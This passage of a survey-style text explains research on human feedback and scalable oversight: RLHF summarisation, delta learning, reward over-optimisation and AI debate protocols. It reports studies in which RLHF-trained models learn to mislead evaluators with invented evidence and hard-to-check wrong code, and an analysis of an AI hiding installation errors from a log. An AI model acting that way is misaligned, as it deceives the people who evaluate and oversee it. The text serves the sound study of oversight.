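In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF with the Bradley–Terry loss to train language models to summarise. Their demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Hired evaluators made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries from various sources, including these demonstrations and the models' own outputs, and the researchers used the comparisons for the RLHF training.

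When a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was trained in this way, evaluators preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on comparisons did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. After adjusting for length, its figure was still about 65 percent.

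Pairs of evaluators agreed on 72 percent of comparisons, and on one set of summaries the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Taking the most common answer from three evaluators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, so some of the disagreement was independent error. The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison and relied on the reward model to learn from many noisy labels.

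Stiennon and colleagues also found a limit to how far the learned direction could be trusted. Training the summariser a little against an early version of the reward model improved the summaries, but training it much harder made them worse, until a higher predicted reward went with a lower human preference. To prevent this, the full training reward includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

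R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here x is the post, y is the summary, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model trained only by imitation. A larger λ keeps the summaries closer to the kind that people have compared.

The experiment shows that human comparisons can train a language model to outperform its human demonstrators. It is weaker evidence that judging is easier than doing, because different people did the two jobs. The researchers trained the evaluators carefully, while the Reddit users were writing for their own readers and had never seen the evaluators' instructions. In a fairer test, the researchers would have paid the evaluators to spend the same amount of time writing good summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive. Human-written summaries can also set a low standard. In a well-known collection of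 news articles, evaluators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

Stiennon and colleagues expect comparisons to be most useful where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. That is plausible for summaries, since a reader can check one against a short post. People may find it much harder to compare work they cannot easily check.

### Can weak answers teach a stronger model?

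In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, evaluators also compared the improving model's own summaries. A harder test is to train a model only on comparisons between answers worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the model can still improve, because the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one may still show what makes an answer better. They used direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

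They first tried this with a language model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81, and almost every word became a heading. The model had learned to add headings but not when to stop, as in the example of the salted soup.

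They then trained a model by always preferring the answer from the larger of two small models, rather than asking people to rank answers. The trained model averaged 57.2 points across 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills.

| Preferred answers came from | That model's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B, over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
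| Qwen 3B, over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Several much stronger models, ranked by GPT-4o | Not applicable | 63.0 |

The first row is the clearest success because the source of the preferred answers scored 11.4 points lower than the model that learned from them. The Qwen 3B answers worked as well as the original training data, which relied on much larger models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the evaluator.

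Geng and colleagues explain the result with a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the cosine α of its angle to the true direction. Let α₀ belong to the student, α₁ to the better teacher and α₂ to the worse one. Preferring the better teacher's answers moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. A short period of training helps if

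(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀N,

where N measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors.

The student can satisfy this condition even if it is better than both teachers. If it is 80 percent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate, at least 90 percent of random teacher pairs will improve it once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, randomly chosen errors almost never point in the same direction, so N is usually close to zero. This again assumes that errors are independent. If the teachers and the student had learned the same misconceptions from the same human text, N could be large.

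*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that the method also works for tasks that need long chains of reasoning. But a difference in quality is not always enough. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, training a model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on answers from one pair of search models lowered a stronger model's score by 1.3 points on one test. It also shows that the rankings can be rough. In most pairs, both answers were wrong. When only one was right, it came from the larger model 84 to 89 percent of the time in search tasks but only 66 to 67 percent of the time in reasoning tasks.

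None of these rankings came from people, though Geng and colleagues suggest that human comparisons of human-level answers might one day train superhuman models. That would require people's preferences to follow quality more closely than any other difference between the answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) points out that two fixed models also differ in habits unrelated to quality. If the better model uses more bullet points, the student may learn to use them too. A larger dataset would contain the same bias.

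## When do human comparisons reward the wrong answer?

Evaluators can only reward differences they notice. Suppose two answers to a medical question are equally clear, but one recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. People who don't know the safe dose will split about evenly between them, just as they would between two equally good answers. The Bradley–Terry model infers the difference in value from the share of votes, so in both cases it assigns the answers about the same value.

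Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes the comparison with the dangerous dose as hard because the decisive difference is hidden, and a comparison of equally good answers as hard because they are close. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are

ℓ = ln(P(i) / P(j)) = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is how much better i would look to someone who had considered everything relevant. β is how much attention people pay to this difference, which can vary between pairs. η covers habits unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first answer. When η is 0, an even vote means that βΔ is close to 0, either because the answers are similar in quality or because nobody notices the difference.

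Lower attention means more votes are needed to tell which answer is better. With η = 0, doing so with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 3.24/(βΔ)² votes. For Δ = 1, that is 324 votes at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01. At β = 0, no number of votes is enough. If η is unknown, the votes are compatible with any values, because some η can always account for the votes. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with inferring goals from behaviour.

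### How correct majorities can give a wrong ranking

In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Log-odds of the votes | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2/3 ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8/3 ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10/3 ε |

The majority is right about every pair. At ε = 0.1, A gets 52.5 percent of the votes against either B or C, and B gets 62 percent against C. This difference could arise if B and C have the same layout, which makes C's flaw stand out, while A is organised differently from both.

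If a single scale of scores could explain these votes, the log-odds of A over C would be ε + 5ε = 6ε. They are only ε, so the Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. Let C's score be 0, A's be x and B's be y. With equally many votes on each pair, fitting the model comes down to minimising

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε. B's clear win over C raises its fitted score above A's, so a system that maximises this score will choose B.

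Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The best single set of scores left 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5 percent unexplained on average, and more than 3.5 percent only one time in twenty. This pattern is called cyclic because the log-odds don't add up to zero around a loop of comparisons, but it doesn't require a majority to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

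The evidence that hidden differences cause the pattern is weak. Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce the pattern, and the result loses statistical significance when ties count as half a win for each side. The misfit is also small, so a single scale describes these votes fairly well.

Scores can fit human votes well even when the votes don't track quality. Suppose people like long answers, which adds an amount b to a long answer's appeal. Scores of βR + b for long answers and βR for short ones, where R is the true value and β is the weight people give it, then fit the votes perfectly. The pattern of votes wouldn't reveal the bias. If β = 0.2 and b = 0.5, a long answer whose true value is 1 lower than a short answer's still wins 57 percent of the votes.

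### What happens when a system trains against these mistakes

A small bias matters more once a system searches for whatever scores highest. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the result reward over-optimisation. The predicted reward keeps rising during training while the true quality peaks and then falls, as happened with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences. Each sourced fact adds 1 to its true quality, each invented statistic subtracts 1, and filler adds nothing. Hurried evaluators like both facts and statistics, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for a fact and 1.5 for a statistic. If a model replaces ten sentences of filler with facts, the predicted reward and the true quality both rise from 0 to 10. If it then replaces the facts with invented statistics, the predicted reward rises to 15 but the true quality falls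 to −10.

With Stiennon and colleagues' penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model π₀, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ).

If a misleading answer scores 1 point more than an honest one, training multiplies its odds against the honest one by exp(1/λ). This factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. A stronger penalty (larger λ) limits the damage, but also limits improvement and leaves the mistake in the reward model.

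### Do people accept more wrong answers after training?

A reward model may give a high score to an answer that uses a trick a person would spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs.

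The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for each program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

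| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the model was trained, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, they judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than a coin toss would. They spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's arguments contained fewer contradictions, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Models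 trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how realistic this training was. The code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

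Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes on a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that companies with less computing power may also have to shorten texts, and that real evaluators lack the time to check long documents. The point about evaluators is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model should answer without the passage. The critique makes the original result a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people. However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the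 human study, so their more accurate model's remaining errors may also have been more convincing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with language models. In one experiment, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. With open models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With commercial models, it increased the change in opinion by only 0.63 points on average. These models were meant to persuade, so the experiment shows what training would favour if evaluators rewarded whatever convinced them, but not how often evaluators do so.

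The study also helps explain why longer answers can win. The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Only 62 percent of those claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also approved flawed answers that were assertive or told them what they wanted to hear.

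### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Even a careful evaluator can reward the wrong behaviour if they cannot see the important events. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user and a failure with a visible error message is worth −4. If the AI hides the message, the failure is harder to repair and worth −5. Installing is therefore worth 1 on average if the AI shows errors and 0.5 if it hides them.

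When the installation is missing from the log, the evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the AI hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried. Not trying is worth 0, so she values such a log at −1 on average. She therefore values hiding errors at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, and training teaches the AI to hide them. To prevent this, she would have to believe that the AI hid a failure in more than 80 percent of these cases.

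An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally prints nothing, but the evaluator takes no output to mean that nothing happened, the AI may learn to produce long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much work she did last week and leaves no time to plan the next week.

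Lang and colleagues call hiding errors deceptive inflation, because it makes the evaluator overestimate the AI's performance more and increases the apparent reward. They call producing unwanted logs overjustification, because it makes her underestimate the performance less but lowers the true reward. Their proof covers cases where what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and training leads to a policy that looks best to her but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof doesn't assume that the AI intends to deceive anyone.

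Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes may not be enough to correct her feedback. Let G be the true value of each possible course of events, and let B be a table of the probabilities she assigns to them after each thing she might see. Another measure of value, G̃, produces exactly the same feedback if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with BG′ = 0,

where c is a constant and G′ is a possible difference in value that averages to zero under her beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI had set errors to be hidden. Her choices therefore cannot show how much she minds the hiding itself. In four tests with simulated evaluators, a method that knew their beliefs found the best policy three times, once by luck according to the researchers, while standard RLHF never did.

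An evaluator may also have to judge advice before she knows how it turns out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with help from chatbots. They could not see the products' features and relied on the chatbot to tell them whether a product met a requirement, such as a certain screen resolution. One chatbot had learned from ratings given right after the conversation. People rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first but 2.65 once they knew whether their purchase met the requirement, and they regretted 64 percent of their purchases.

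A second chatbot was trained on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome. People rated it 3.69 before and 3.71 after, and regretted 23 percent of their purchases. The real shoppers' ratings are good evidence that immediate approval can mislead, although a language model supplied the training feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF raised satisfaction in a shopping task while making unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. The effect varies by fault. On an automatic test of sycophancy, where lower is better, Liang and colleagues' first chatbot scored 0.685 before training and 0.700 after.

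### How far do experts agree?

Expert evaluators should notice more than non-experts, but they don't always agree on what makes an answer good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using the same instructions. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The disagreement was systematic, because each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise between these philosophies, and adding more psychiatrists would not settle which is right.

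Evaluators agree more often in some other fields. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, about as often as the evaluators of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. They agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

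High raw agreement can be misleading when most answers fall into one category. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 60 percent on how significant it was. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

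For correctness, κ was only 0.28. This implies that the scientists would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance, because they accepted most criticisms. Another measure, less sensitive to such lopsided ratings, gave 0.82.

More specific questions seem to help experts agree. Experts in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) disagreed completely on 7.7 percent of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but on 19.8 percent of rating-scale questions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders who wrote their own marking schemes came within ten percentage points of each other less than half the time.

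Shared criteria can help raters agree even when they aren't experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among raters who used criteria developed with clinicians to assess responses to people with symptoms of psychosis. But raters who apply the same standard can still all miss the same flaw. Factual flaws can be hard to judge even for specialists. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), four experts agreed less about the accuracy of imaging reports than about their completeness.

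### Which remedies address which errors?

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More evaluators | Independent errors | Mistakes that most evaluators share |
| Expert evaluators | Flaws that take knowledge to notice | Conflicting standards and unseen events |
| More time | Flaws that a careful check would reveal | Missing knowledge or information |
| Showing outcomes | False expectations about the result | Harm that the outcome doesn't reveal |
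| Models of general preferences | Distortion from forcing votes onto one scale | Mistakes in the votes themselves |
| AI critiques | Flaws that people can confirm once someone points them out | Flaws that the critic misses or people cannot check |

More time would probably have helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The correct answers came from people without a time limit. But the study did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it cannot show how much changing either would help.

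Recording how long people take could also help to interpret their choices, because a single choice gives almost no information about the size of the difference between the options. Xing analysed 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But the differences in this task were all visible, and someone who overlooks a dangerous dose may choose quickly and confidently.

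Models of general preferences drop the assumption that every answer has a single score. One version, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. In Xing's example it would choose A, which wins both of its comparisons, so it avoids the mistake of the Bradley–Terry model. But if most people prefer a wrong answer, such as the one with the dangerous dose, the policy will choose that answer.

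An AI critic could tell the evaluator that the dose is ten times too high and where to check this. She would then see a difference she might otherwise miss, provided that the critic is correct and she can confirm it. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for evaluators had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic can also mislead, which is one reason to let a second AI respond to it, as in debate.

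## What must a judge be able to do for debate to favour the truth?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge. Two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so training favours whatever statements win. Once trained, a system can answer questions without debating.

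The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about the passport or the express service beforehand, but she had to keep listening. If she had stopped after Alice's reply, she would have chosen Alaska for a reason that Bob could answer. The debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

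### How a debate narrows to one small claim

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Under the rules, she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob then names a half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
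| 9 to 16 | 2 up to 12, then 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 up to 10, then 1 | 0 and 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 for 9, 0 for 10 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 9 is 3 × 3. If Alice's total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must also be false, though she can choose which. For primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds and the judge would still test only one number.

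It helps the judge if a dishonest debater has to commit to an answer. Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. The honest program won 89 percent of the time when the liar had to name one wrong digit in advance, and 74 percent when the liar could change its answer.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to describe how far this could go. They model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. In the table, ∃x means that Alice can find a statement x, and ∀y means that the result holds whatever Bob replies.

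| What people do | The answer is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question themselves | H(q) | P |
| Check an answer that an AI found | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Judge one statement and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judge a debate with many rounds | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The top row corresponds to pure imitation. PSPACE, in the bottom row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who would always reach the right answer if both debaters argued perfectly.

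Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no real system will debate perfectly on every such problem. The theorem also describes a judge who applies her rules without error. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether people reach that threshold.

### How many judgements does a debate cost?

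Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, this takes

log₂ s + 3 bits.

The judge needs to read 23 bits to judge a debate about a calculation with a million steps, and 43 bits for one with a trillion steps. These numbers can't be reduced much, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits in any debate.

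Most of those bits only point the judge to where she should look, so she evaluates a single step. Debate therefore requires little work from her, but one mistake can give the win to the wrong side. The proof assumes that she makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### What the judge must get right

A judge has to decide the final claim correctly even if she dislikes the conclusion it supports. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Since a debate follows only one line of argument, a debater's refutation may also rely on a premise that both AI debaters accept and the judge rejects.

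The judge doesn't have to understand every word of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to a single inference simple enough for her to check, even if it contained terms she didn't know.

A judge can fail in two ways when checking a claim, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) measures with separate error rates. The check may let a false claim through, as when she tests whether 9 is prime by asking whether it is odd. Or she may carry out a good check wrongly, for example by making a mistake when dividing 9 by 3.

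The judge must also base her decision on the disputed point and ignore the general impression each side makes. The rules let a debater win by exposing one flaw in the other's case, however many good points the other made. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing argument even after the debater who made it has misled them elsewhere. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), when one side used an argument designed to exploit a bias, judges who explained their decisions chose that side 62 percent of the time.

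Some questions have no answer that a debate of reasonable length can establish. On these questions, the judge should reward a debater who admits this and defends the admission successfully. If she accepts such admissions too easily, the debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known.

### When neither debater can find the false step

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the lie. Real systems have limited computing power and may not know where the lie is. Beth Barnes described this difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with another example about primes.

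When a number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from the quick test that exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, but neither can tell which.

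Bob has to pick a range, and he has a 10 percent chance of picking the one that contains the factor. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and Bob picks again. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked correctly every time is one in a million. The debate almost always ends at a range with no factor in it, the judge correctly confirms this, and Alice wins despite her lie. A better judge would not help, because the judge has made no mistake.

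Barnes's work showed that such arguments can arise without anyone planning them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win under stricter rules. But those rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. If Alice had written a large program, she would have to document how and why every part of it works. The debaters could no longer save effort by exploring only the part in dispute.

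### Estimating where a flaw might be

In the prover–estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice is the prover and Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
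4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains.

On average, Alice's reward in each round is

w × a × (p_new − p_old).

Here p_old is Bob's estimate for the claim under discussion, and p_new is the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces p_new, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The number a is 1 if Alice said that Bob's estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 otherwise. The weight w rises each round and reaches 1 in the last. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

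Bob now has a good reply to the ten ranges. He says the number isn't prime and each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range, says 90 percent is too low, and a person then checks it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It can be positive only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

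However, Bob could make the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He would claim that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. An honest Alice could show only that his estimate for any one subclaim was off by 0.1, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion. If they split claims this way three times, the error she could expose would shrink to 0.001.

To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being changed, and the changes may coincide in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if

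P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

The argument about the ten ranges has ρ = 10, since a 10 percent chance of error in each subclaim can overturn the conclusion every time. Suppose someone believes that a drug works if most studies support that conclusion, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are 99 studies or 9,900. The errors that an honest Alice can expose shrink with each round, and the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round to make up for this.

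If there are d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, provided that her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim in it. If she answers correctly only a fraction c of the time, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by doing more computation. Training should therefore favour correct answers. The guarantee is an average over many questions and doesn't ensure that the right side wins every debate. Bob's work is comparable to Alice's if each claim has only a few subclaims, but the limit on it grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim.

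When an argument is unstable, Alice loses even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgements. But requiring stability rules out most mathematical proofs, where one false line can ruin the result, so they suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects the definition of stability, because an error in the original had undermined the main theorem.

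### Choosing subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, Bob shows this and Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

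Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim. If fewer than half really do, at least a quarter of the papers she listed as supportive are not, so Bob has at least a 25 percent chance of finding a bad one by picking from her list at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

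With d levels of subclaims, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 300 times raises it to about 99 percent. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes 300 judgements. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the third level would take 970,299.

This guarantee applies to every question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas in prover–estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it uses only people's answers to questions and nothing about how they reach them. In the example with ρ = 4, any such method that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 52 human judgements. So when Bob can't find the flaw, settling the question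 takes dozens or hundreds of human judgements instead of one.

These proofs treat the person's final answer as correct by definition. If judges wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95 percent of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied.

Asking several people about each claim would help if their errors were independent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest doing this, or rephrasing the question, so that a few wrong human answers don't change the result. Under that condition, their method can check a single AI's work without an opponent. They wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

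### Errors that debaters can steer towards

Adding judges or repeating debates will not remove a mistake that most people make. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. He lets Bob choose up to that fraction of questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them. If both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions. An argument with several independent lines of support has a better chance than one that depends on a single answer, which Bob can rewrite.

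It is hard to specify which questions we mean when we assume that a judge is wrong on only a small fraction of them. A judge might be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions people normally ask her, but the debaters could learn to end every debate on one of those, and she would then be wrong every time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume a limit on how often the judge gets those questions wrong.

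A commenter on Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers to compare against. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which sets ε by what is practical rather than by how often judges are wrong.

Judges may not know what mistakes to look for. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that modern AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways.

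Combining pieces of evidence is also hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If most of the papers in Li and colleagues' example relied on the same faulty dataset, a majority of papers would be weak evidence for a claim, even if the judge assessed each one as well as she could.

### Which assumptions remain if the proofs hold?

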